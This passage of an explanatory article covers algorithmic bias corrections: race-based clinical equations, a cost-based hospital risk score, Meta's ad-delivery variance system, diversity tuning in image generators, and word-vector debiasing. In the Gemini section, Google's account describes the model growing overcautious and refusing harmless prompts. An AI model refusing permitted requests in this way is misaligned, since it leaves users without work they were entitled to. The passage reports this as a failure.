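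Researchers can check a kidney estimate against measured GFR, but they have no similar measurement for checking a lung reference, because the reference defines what counts as normal. If pollution or poverty has damaged the lungs of many people in the reference group, a race-specific equation counts that damage as healthy. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* provided an indirect check by following patients at one centre over time. Black patients whose rating changed from normal to abnormal under the race-neutral equation later had much the same lung function trajectory as those rated abnormal by both equations. White patients whose rating changed to normal resembled those rated normal by both. So dropping race may well have made the lung ratings more accurate, although it widened the gap in kidney errors.

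Many other tools still include race. The Markup cites a March 2025 count of 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, five medical devices, five laboratory results and one therapy recommendation. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions are moving away from such tools.

### A risk score that predicted spending

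A model can also disadvantage Black patients without using race. US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which provide extra appointments and dedicated nurses to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital. They had the scores, the data used to calculate them and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients.

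The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so in effect a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

The developers had trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, assuming that sicker patients cost more. They do on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. The model learned this difference in spending as if it were a difference in need, which is a case of label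 bias.

Checking the score against costs would not have revealed the problem, because the model predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Predicting costs more accurately would have made the score reproduce the gap in care more closely.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used health records from the year being predicted, so a hospital could not have made them at the time of prediction.

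### Changing what the model predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same kinds of data, excluding race. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of active chronic conditions. They tested each model on patients who were not in its training data. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

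| Model predicts | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked highest-risk. The new model also found more illness overall, so it was better at the programme's stated task. It was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

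The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Part of the remainder may come from the cost component they kept. They planned to include improvements of this kind in a later version of the product, so the 84% is a test result, not a measured effect on patients' care.

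### Why a bonus for Black patients would have fallen short

The hospital could have kept the cost score and offset the gap by adding $1,801 to every Black patient's predicted cost. Suppose it enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, and four patients apply:

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | After the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, rarely sees a doctor | 6 | $7,000 | $8,801 |
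| Black, often sees a doctor | 3 | $9,000 | $10,801 |
| White, rarely sees a doctor | 6 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| White, often sees a doctor | 3 | $10,500 | $10,500 |

The bonus gives a place to the Black patient who already gets regular care, but both of the sickest patients still miss out. A larger bonus would eventually admit the Black patient with six conditions, but only after every Black patient with higher spending. Adding the same amount to every score in a group, multiplying the scores by the same factor, as the kidney equation did, or lowering the group's cut-off can't change the order of patients within that group. The hospital would still be ranking them by spending.

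The simulation that raised the Black share to 46.5% has the same limitation, because its swaps work much like a lower cut-off for Black patients and a higher one for white patients. The relabelled model selected a smaller share of Black patients, but because it ranked everyone by predicted illness, it could also move up a sick white patient who seldom saw a doctor.

Another simulation by the researchers indicates how much information about health a cost score leaves unused. They grouped patients with similar cost scores and chose some from each group for the programme. When they chose at random, the selected patients had 3.4% of all active chronic conditions, and 18.3% of them were Black. When they chose the patients with the highest predicted number of conditions, those figures rose to 6.4% and 26.9%, while the selected patients' share of total costs stayed the same. The doctors who made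 the real enrolment decisions had improved only slightly on the score, as 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black.

### What the new label may still miss

The number of chronic conditions in a patient's record is also an imperfect label, because a condition counts only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, their records may leave out some of their illnesses, and a model trained on those records would keep some of the bias.

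Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same risk score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The kidney comparison used creatinine, so part of that gap may reflect the difference the race factor was meant to correct. The diabetes comparison used HbA1c, which also varies with ethnicity for reasons other than the disease. Blood pressure is a more direct measure, and Black patients' systolic pressure was 5.7 points higher.

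Even a perfect record of illness would not show which patients the programme would help most. An extra nurse may be unable to help some very sick patients, but could keep someone with a single poorly controlled condition out of hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues note that finding the patients who would benefit most is a question of cause and effect, and that health systems avoid it by assuming that the people with the greatest needs benefit most.

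## Meta's correction of who sees housing ads

Researchers made the hospital risk score fairer by changing what it predicted, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, mostly offset the bias in who sees housing ads. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, it built a system that adjusts an advertiser's bid while an ad is running, so that the people who see the ad resemble the people it targets. The system reduces racial skew, but in independent tests it also made ads more expensive, so fewer people saw them.

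### How a neutral ad gets a skewed audience

A landlord advertising on Facebook chooses a target audience, such as all adults within 15 miles of a building. Meta then holds an auction each time one of those people is about to reach an advertising slot. The ad with the highest total value wins, and Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains how the company calculates it:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

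The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a given person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad.

Suppose the landlord bids $2 per click and the ad's quality adds 0.5 cents. The model predicts that 1% of women and 0.8% of men will click. The ad is worth 2.5 cents when shown to a woman and 2.1 cents when shown to a man. If the best rival ad is worth 2.3 cents, every woman sees the landlord's ad and no man does. Rival ads vary in practice, which reduces the effect, but an auction can still turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in audience. Delivery can also be skewed when the predictions are identical, for example if other advertisers bid more to reach women.

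Meta gives two reasons why predictions might differ between groups. A model trained on too narrow a set of people may predict a group's interest incorrectly, and better training could fix that. But the prediction may also be correct, because a history of exclusion from the housing market can shape what people look for and click on. In that case, a more accurate model would still reproduce the gap.

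### The lawsuit and two attempts at removal

The U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its algorithms used race, sex and other protected characteristics to decide who received housing ads. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the suit was its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act and alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Meta settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, and agreed to build a correction that an outside reviewer would check.

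Meta had already tried to remove the bias from "Lookalike" audiences, a tool that let advertisers reach people who resembled their existing customers. For housing, employment and credit ads, Meta replaced it with a version that ignored age, gender and zip code. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that an audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues found the new audiences were still demographically biased. The settlement required Meta to stop using the new version for housing ads.

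Meta has also been deleting features from the models that deliver these ads. It looks for features that use characteristics people report about themselves, or whose names suggest they could identify a protected group. Such a search can miss proxies with innocuous names. Meta expected that such steps would not always eliminate the differences in who sees an ad.

### Measuring the skew

Meta calls its correction the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It compares two ratios for each group, both based on impressions, meaning the number of times an ad appears on someone's screen:

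eligible ratio = the group's share of all ad impressions that the target audience received in the past 30 days, from any advertiser

delivery ratio = the group's share of this ad's impressions

The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios across all groups. If the eligible ratio is 50% men and 50% women, and the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, then

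variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

To match the target, a tenth of this ad's impressions would have to move from women to men. The ad would just meet the settlement's looser limit of 10%, although women received one and a half times as many impressions as men.

The eligible ratio depends on both how many people the advertiser targets and how much they use Meta's apps. If a target audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the women see 60 ads for every 40 the men see, the eligible ratio of men to women is 40/60. An ad delivered in that ratio would have no variance.

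### Changing the bid and leaving the prediction alone

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they and other Meta engineers built the system, which they classify as post-processing. It counts an ad's impressions in batches and updates the variance after each one. Before each auction, a model called the controller receives a summary of the viewer's past activity and the direction of the ad's current skew. It then decides whether to apply a multiplier to the advertiser's side of the total value:

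total value = bid × estimated action rate × VRS multiplier + ad quality

In the landlord's case, a multiplier of 1.25 for men would raise the ad's value from 2.1 to 2.5 cents, the same as for women. The model would still predict that only 0.8% of men will click. VRS is an offset because it doesn't correct that prediction if it is wrong, or change rival bids if they cause the skew. Meta says the system works "agnostic to source of variance" because the sources are hard to tell apart.

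In the published design, the upward adjustment is the same size for every housing ad. Timmaraju and colleagues used past auctions to choose a size that would lift an ad to first place about 40% of the time. A second version can also lower an ad's value, which drops it to last place about 85% of the time.

The controller does not receive anyone's race or sex. To train it, the engineers applied boosts at random in a simulation and scored each batch by subtracting the impressions that went to over-served groups from those that went to under-served ones. The controller learned to predict each batch's score by adding up a value for each viewer, so it in effect learned which kinds of activity are typical of which group. The system therefore corrects the skew using proxies for race and sex, and such proxies can also cause the skew.

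Separate controllers for sex and race vote on each adjustment, and the system does not boost the ad when their votes differ. In Meta's two-week test on live ads, boosts alone reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. Adding downward adjustments raised those reductions to 76% and 54%. The second version works partly by showing ads less often to the over-served group, which can reduce that group's access to the ads without increasing anyone else's.

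### The compliance targets

The settlement sets targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. The table compares these targets with the results for May to August 2024 in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consultancy, as the outside reviewer, and the Department accepted it.

| Limit on variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
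| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse had little way to check the totals and received no information about costs.

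Meta does not record users' race, so the racial figures also rely on estimates, which Meta makes from surname and zip code with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a given Black American is three times as likely as a given white American to live in a certain zip code. The odds that someone with that name and zip code is Black are then 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Meta uses a threshold of 50%, so this person counts as Black. In tests on artificial data, Guidehouse found that changing the threshold changed the measured variance, but it accepted 50% as standard practice. Meta also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

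An ad with a thousand impressions counts as much towards the targets as one with a million. Imana and colleagues calculated the possible effect of this using nearly 33,000 political ads, assuming that housing ads vary in size similarly. If Meta left the largest 19% of ads uncorrected, as the 81% target for race would allow, 79% of all impressions would go uncorrected. They have no evidence that Meta does this. In Guidehouse's figures, ads with over 1,000 impressions did slightly better than the wider group, though this is weak evidence about the very largest campaigns.

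Counting impressions can also hide an uneven audience, because an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as evenly split. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) therefore argues that the target should be reach, the number of different people who see an ad. She also criticises the system for ignoring combinations of traits. Suppose an ad has 400 impressions among Black men, 400 among white women, and 100 each among Black women and white men. Each race and each sex then has 500 impressions, so the variance from an even target is zero, even though Black women have a quarter as many impressions as Black men. The lawsuit also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, national origin and family status, which VRS does not correct.

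### Thirty-six ads with and without the correction

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running pairs of identical ads and labelling one of each pair as a housing ad, which switches VRS on. Leaving a real housing ad unlabelled would have broken Meta's rules, so they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget. They drew the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. They ran 18 pairs to measure variance by race and 18 to measure it by sex.

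Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests without the housing label, but with the label it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the labelled ads. This is partly circular and favours a good result, but the effect is probably small. A separate estimate, based on how many people from each group Meta had matched to accounts, gave almost the same ratios (43% Black instead of 42%, and 45% male in both).

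Across all 36 pairs, the labelled ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. These are largely the same effect, since both ads in a pair had the same budget. Before the test, Meta had argued that its multipliers would not necessarily change what advertisers pay, because the final price also depends on competing ads and on quality. In these tests, Meta passed the higher cost on to the advertisers.

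The hair product ad was the clearest case of skew, with 60–65% of its impressions going to Black users when it had no label. In four of its six tests, both groups saw the ad less once the correction was on. In a fifth, one group saw it much less, and the other's views did not rise to match. Some of these drops may be due to chance, because the two ads in each pair ran on different audiences and competed against different ads. The overall fall in reach is based on many more tests.

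The housing label may also have effects besides turning on VRS. Meta removes sensitive features from the models that deliver housing ads, and less precise predictions could explain some of the extra cost.

A further test of the hair product ad helps separate the effects of the two changes. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that Meta extended VRS to employment and credit ads in October 2023. Meta also deletes the same kinds of features for those ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the ad as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users, close to the estimated target of 42%. With an employment or credit label, the share was 55–60%, slightly below the 60–65% without a label. Deleting features evidently did not remove most of the skew, so the stronger correction for housing ads probably comes from VRS. The settlement's targets apply only to housing, which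 may explain why Meta corrects the other ads much less.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler correction. They split the $20 into four separate $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 ad under VRS, again in 36 tests. In the vast majority, splitting the budget reached more Black people, white people, women and men, at a lower cost per person.

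One possible reason is that a VRS boost wins auctions the ad would otherwise have lost, and those auctions may be expensive. A separate campaign for each group can target the cheapest ad slots within that group. The comparison shows that a more balanced audience can cost less than it does under VRS, but not why.

Splitting the budget is also an offset. It stops groups from competing for the same money but leaves the model's predictions and other advertisers' bids unchanged. Within the women's campaign, for instance, the ad still goes to the women the model expects to click. Equal budgets also do not guarantee equal impressions. If 1,000 impressions cost $10 for one group and $12.50 for another, $10 buys 1,000 impressions in the first group and 800 in the second.

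Advertisers could rarely do this themselves, because they seldom know the race of their audience and Meta bars them from targeting housing ads by sex. Meta could do it for them using the estimates of race it already makes. Those estimates would be less reliable than the voter records in the experiment, so the results might be worse.

The researchers also suggest letting people switch off Meta's "relevance" optimisation for housing, employment and credit ads, so that predictions of whether they will click no longer affect which of these ads they see. This comes closer to removing the bias, but competition from other advertisers could still skew delivery.

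### After June 2026

The Justice Department concluded in January 2023 that Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) would substantially reduce the variances in who sees housing ads. The agreement announced in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* put Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026. Austin, a Meta vice president, described the system as part of a longer effort to distribute ads more fairly and promised to keep posting the reviewer's reports.

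There appears to be no public account of what happened when the oversight was due to end. Meta last updated that announcement in December 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists five reviewer reports, the latest revised in December 2024. So it is unclear whether Meta still applies VRS to housing ads, or how strictly. If Meta has switched VRS off, the skew has probably returned, because the multiplier never changed the predictions or rival bids that caused the skew.

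## Image generators that add diversity to prompts

An image generator that has learned to associate scientists with men mostly produces images of men when a user asks for a scientist. To offset such biases, OpenAI and Google adjusted their generators to show a wider range of people. Google's adjustment also changed the race of people in historical scenes, and in February 2024 the company stopped its generator from producing images of people while it worked on a fix.

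### What the models learn about occupations

Many image generators are diffusion models. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and an image network uses them to turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. Different noise gives a different picture, so one prompt produces a distribution of people. *LightFair* (2025) found that in Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, the text encoder introduces gender bias and the image network amplifies it.

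Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, examined 8,000 images of 20 occupations from four versions of Stable Diffusion. Women are 48% of American scientists, but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the images, depending on the version. The 48% figure covers a broad official category, but even among physicists about 20% are women. The images also showed mostly men in some occupations where most workers are women. In one version, 31% of hair stylists were women, compared with 92% in the workforce. The share of men across all occupations did not fall steadily in newer versions. It was 77% in the oldest version, 81% in the third and 70% in the newest.

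The size of the skew depends on what the images are compared with. Women were 0% to 6% of the firefighters in the images and are 8% of American firefighters, so the images are close to the workforce but far from the general population. A developer who wants the images to show a larger share of women than the workforce has is choosing a different target, as with the image search for "CEO".

### OpenAI's change to DALL-E 2

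According to ForkLog, OpenAI announced a fix for its generator DALL-E 2 on July 18, 2022. The fix was meant to reflect the diversity of the world's population. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company applies it "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" describes a person without specifying race or gender. In internal tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the fix. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

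OpenAI's announcement does not explain the mechanism either. Many people infer that the system added words to users' prompts. A press report reposted by the AI Incident Database describes text that users had not asked for in some DALL-E 2 images. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, said in the report that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt. If the system had added "female" to a request for a person holding a sign, the word could have ended up on the sign. This evidence is good but circumstantial.

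Suppose the inference is right. Let q be the share of women the model produces for an occupation, and w the share of prompts to which the system adds "female". If the model always follows the added word, the new share of women is

w + (1 − w) × q

For firefighters, with q = 3%, the system needs a w of about 48% to reach an even split. The same w would raise an occupation from 90% female to 95%. The system therefore needs a different w for each occupation, or it can add "male" or "female" to every prompt with equal probability, which gives an even split whatever q is.

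Either way, this is an offset, because the model has not changed. If OpenAI stopped adding the words, women would again be 3% of the firefighters. The added words also correct only the attribute they name. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, with prompts that named a race or nationality. They scored the faces with software trained on human ratings of attractiveness. On both main measures, every generator's "White" faces scored higher than its "Black" faces. The average gaps were 0.61 and 0.74 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 and 0.38 in photographs of real people, so bias in the scoring software is unlikely to fully explain the gaps. A system that adds "Black" to a prompt will get more Black faces, but the model's other associations with the word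 will still affect how those faces look.

OpenAI had corrected a different problem during training. Models trained on data filtered to remove graphic and explicit pictures sometimes generated fewer images of women than models trained on the original data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a technique to counter this. The technique changes what the model learns, but it addresses the distortion from the filter, not the skew already in the data.

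### The Gemini episode

Google added image generation to Gemini, its conversational app, in early February 2024. Pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings angered users, as did apparent refusals to show white people (Gizmodo, *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery*, 2024). Google had paused Gemini's generation of images of people by February 22 (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024).

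The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He confirmed that the feature used a model called Imagen 2 and that Google had tuned it to show a range of people for prompts such as someone walking a dog. He said the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that over time the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. He added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

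Raghavan did not say what the tuning consisted of. It could have been words added to prompts, further training or both. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) describes such fixes as prompt engineering and contrasts them with making the training data more diverse. Prompt engineering is a reasonable guess about Gemini, but Google's explanation neither confirms it nor rules it out.

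Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether added words can cause this kind of error. They could not use Gemini, which no longer generated people, so they asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to show participants in historical events. Their benchmark has 756 cases, 600 of them about race. For each image, software checked which of seven racial groups appeared and compared them with the groups that Wikipedia indicated had taken part. These are the results for race with DALL-E 3:

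| Instruction | Groups correctly included or left out | Groups shown beyond the true number, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of diversity | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, after looking up the facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |

In the last row, a language model first read Wikipedia passages about the participants and added what it found to the prompt. This more than reversed the loss. DALL-E 3 was often wrong even without the diversity instruction, so the instruction worsened an existing weakness.

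### An offset that ignores context

The prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify race or sex, so an image generator can vary both and still produce what the user asked for. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race either, but the historical setting largely determines it. A rule that adds diversity whenever a prompt doesn't specify race would apply to both prompts, correcting the model's bias in images of doctors but making the images of soldiers historically inaccurate.

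*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced a small benchmark for both kinds of error. It has 20 descriptions that leave race and sex open, such as "farmer", 20 that imply a sex, such as "pope", and 20 that imply a race. One score falls when a generator shows people who don't fit the description, such as female popes. The other falls when it leaves out people who do, such as female farmers. Most generators, including Google's later Imagen 3, did well on the first score and poorly on the second. Adobe's Firefly included the widest range of people but more often showed people who didn't fit the description.

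They then tried several offsets on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering images at random towards a sex or race made the model show more people who didn't fit the description. Having a language model work out which attributes the description left open and then rewrite the prompt gave the best results on both scores. So adding words can work well if the system checks the context first, but the benchmark has only 60 descriptions and covers few of the cases users might raise.

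### When equal treatment is the error

Language models make a related mistake when they treat groups identically even though a relevant fact or law distinguishes them. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classed 32 as rewarding identical treatment. It introduced eight new benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 where it does not. One question asks which headwear a clothing store with a no-hats rule could prohibit. Under US law, the store could prohibit a baseball cap but may have to accommodate a hijab.

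Four benchmarks test facts, such as law and employment statistics. The other four depend on values, such as whether a stereotype does more harm when applied to one group than to another. People can reasonably reject some of those values, so Wang and colleagues advise against averaging the eight scores.

They use two measures. Let A be the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and F the number of times a model wrongly distinguishes between groups in the other 1,000:

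difference awareness = A ÷ 1,000

contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + F)

Suppose a model gets 600 of the first set right and draws 200 false distinctions in the second. It scores 0.60 on difference awareness and 0.75 on contextual awareness. If an instruction to be unbiased reduces the correct answers to 400 and the false distinctions to 50, contextual awareness rises to 0.89 because the model makes fewer false distinctions, but difference awareness falls to 0.40. A model that always treated groups the same would score zero on difference awareness.

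Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

They also gave three of the larger models four different instructions to avoid bias. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the questions about values. Some models changed correct factual answers, for example from saying that women were overrepresented in an occupation to saying that neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum, possibly because the instruction made models less willing to deny asylum to both groups. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to make more unwarranted distinctions. A single general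 instruction is therefore unlikely to be enough, because the model has to judge each case.

### Retraining the image model

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), Shen, Du and colleagues changed Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself. During training, the model generates a batch of faces and a classifier estimates the sex and race of each. The method then computes the smallest set of changes that would give the batch the desired mix, and adjusts the text encoder to produce that mix. A penalty discourages other changes to the images. The researchers trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others.

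They measured bias as the average difference between groups' shares of the images. For two sexes, 0 means an even split and 1 means only one sex appears. With their four racial categories, the maximum is 0.5.

| Method | Gender bias | Racial bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Sentence about equality added to the prompt | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Retrained text encoder | 0.16 | 0.09 |

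For a single occupation, a gender bias of 0.67 means a split of about 84% to 16%, and 0.16 means a split of 58% to 42%. The added sentence stated only that anyone can hold the job, so the comparison does not show that retraining works better than adding "male" or "female" at random. Retraining worked less well on prompts with more varied wording. On 40 such prompts from an existing dataset, racial bias fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

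This is closer to removal, because the model produces a more even mix without extra words in the prompt. But the training data and the image network stay the same, so the new encoder may partly be compensating for bias in the network. Retraining the network as well reduced gender bias further, but it could spoil skin texture and produce faces that the classifier labeled as one sex and human viewers as the other.

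*FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steers the model by adding a learned vector at the few layers that most affect how a person's race or sex appears. The vector offsets the bias inside the model without changing the weights.

Friedrich and colleagues note that models fine-tuned for diversity also tend to add it where it doesn't belong. A model trained to produce an even mix of doctors could apply the same mix to medieval knights.

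### Image generators in 2025 and 2026

Recent generators still have strong defaults. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 images with four prompts, including "a person" and "someone". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced women 94% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men 71% of the time. Software classified about 96% of the people in each model's images as white. Small changes in wording had large effects on OpenAI's model, which produced 99% men for "a human being" but 28% for "someone". Balestri used the companies' APIs, so the consumer apps may give different results if they adjust prompts.

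Asking for diversity can replace one uniform result with another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared plain prompts with prompts that asked for diversity. Google's Imagen 4 went from showing only white CEOs to showing no white CEOs, and xAI's Grok-2 went from showing no female CEOs to showing only female ones. With FLUX.1, the share of female CEOs fell from 56% to 33%. Each figure comes from at most ten images, so the FLUX.1 result could easily be due to chance, but a complete reversal is much less likely to be. Language models can also overcorrect in this way when they screen résumés.

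Historical accuracy is harder to assess. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) used three open models to generate 30,000 images of everyday activities in historical periods. Their software detected anachronisms, such as a laptop in the 1930s, in 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's images of the 19th century and 25% of its images of the 1930s. These rates are rough, because the software's results matched human judgments only about 75% of the time. The people in all three models' images also often differed from a language model's estimates of who would have taken part. FLUX.1, for example, showed more men than estimated, even in scenes of cooking. These models can therefore misrepresent the past without any instruction to add diversity. There appears to be no comparable test of the commercial generators of 2026, so it is unclear how often they still make the kind of mistake that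 led Google to pause Gemini's images of people.

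## Erasing gender from word vectors, and later attempts at erasure

Adding words to a prompt doesn't change an image generator's associations. Text researchers have tried to go further and delete a group attribute from the numbers a model computes with. The best-known early attempt, in 2016, removed gender from word vectors along a single direction, but most of the bias survived. Later methods have mathematical guarantees, but only against certain ways of recovering the attribute.

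### Words as vectors

A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding of 3 million words and phrases from Google News, each with a vector of 300 numbers. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "king" is about the same as that between "woman" and "queen", so a program can solve analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

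Other software used these vectors as input, so the associations could affect its results. Suppose a search engine ranks two student web pages that are identical except for the names John and Mary. Computer science terms are closer to male names in the embedding, so a search for a computer science student could put John's page first.

### Projecting out the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The *gender direction*, g, is the direction that best summarises the ten differences. They measured a word's bias by how far its vector w extends along g, which is the projection w·g.

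Their correction subtracts this part of the vector and rescales the rest to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) ÷ ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The erasure method skips words that are gendered by definition, such as "sister". A further step makes every neutral word equally close to both words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather".

In two dimensions, let the gender direction g be (1, 0), with positive numbers on the female side, and let the second coordinate stand for medicine. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8) and "surgeon" is (−0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the gender part of "nurse" leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). The same steps give "surgeon" an identical vector.

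The correction worked well on the test it was built for. Crowd workers judged 150 analogies that the embedding generated from "she" and "he", rating 19% as stereotyped before the correction and 6% after. The corrected embedding also did about as well as the original on standard tests of word similarity.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also link neutral words to each other. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. These links seemed weaker after the correction, but the researchers had no reliable way to check. Their measure compares two words' similarity with and without the gender direction, so it is zero for any two corrected words, whatever other associations remain.

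### What survived the projection

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for the remaining bias. They took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words in the original vectors, leaving out words gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict whether each was originally female-biased or male-biased, then tested it on 4,000 others. They ran both tests on a second method, by Zhao and colleagues, which trains new vectors with most of the gender information in one coordinate that users can drop.

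| Test | Original vectors | After projection | Standard vectors | Without the gender coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters match the words' original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the original bias | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Guessing would score 50%. The projection removed the bias that Bolukbasi and colleagues measured, but the vectors still contained most of the information about which words had been biased and in which direction.

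The two-dimensional example hides the reason, because it has only one other coordinate. Add a third, which is positive for words common in articles about care and service and negative for words common in articles about command and risk:

| Word | Gender, medicine, care (before) | After projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
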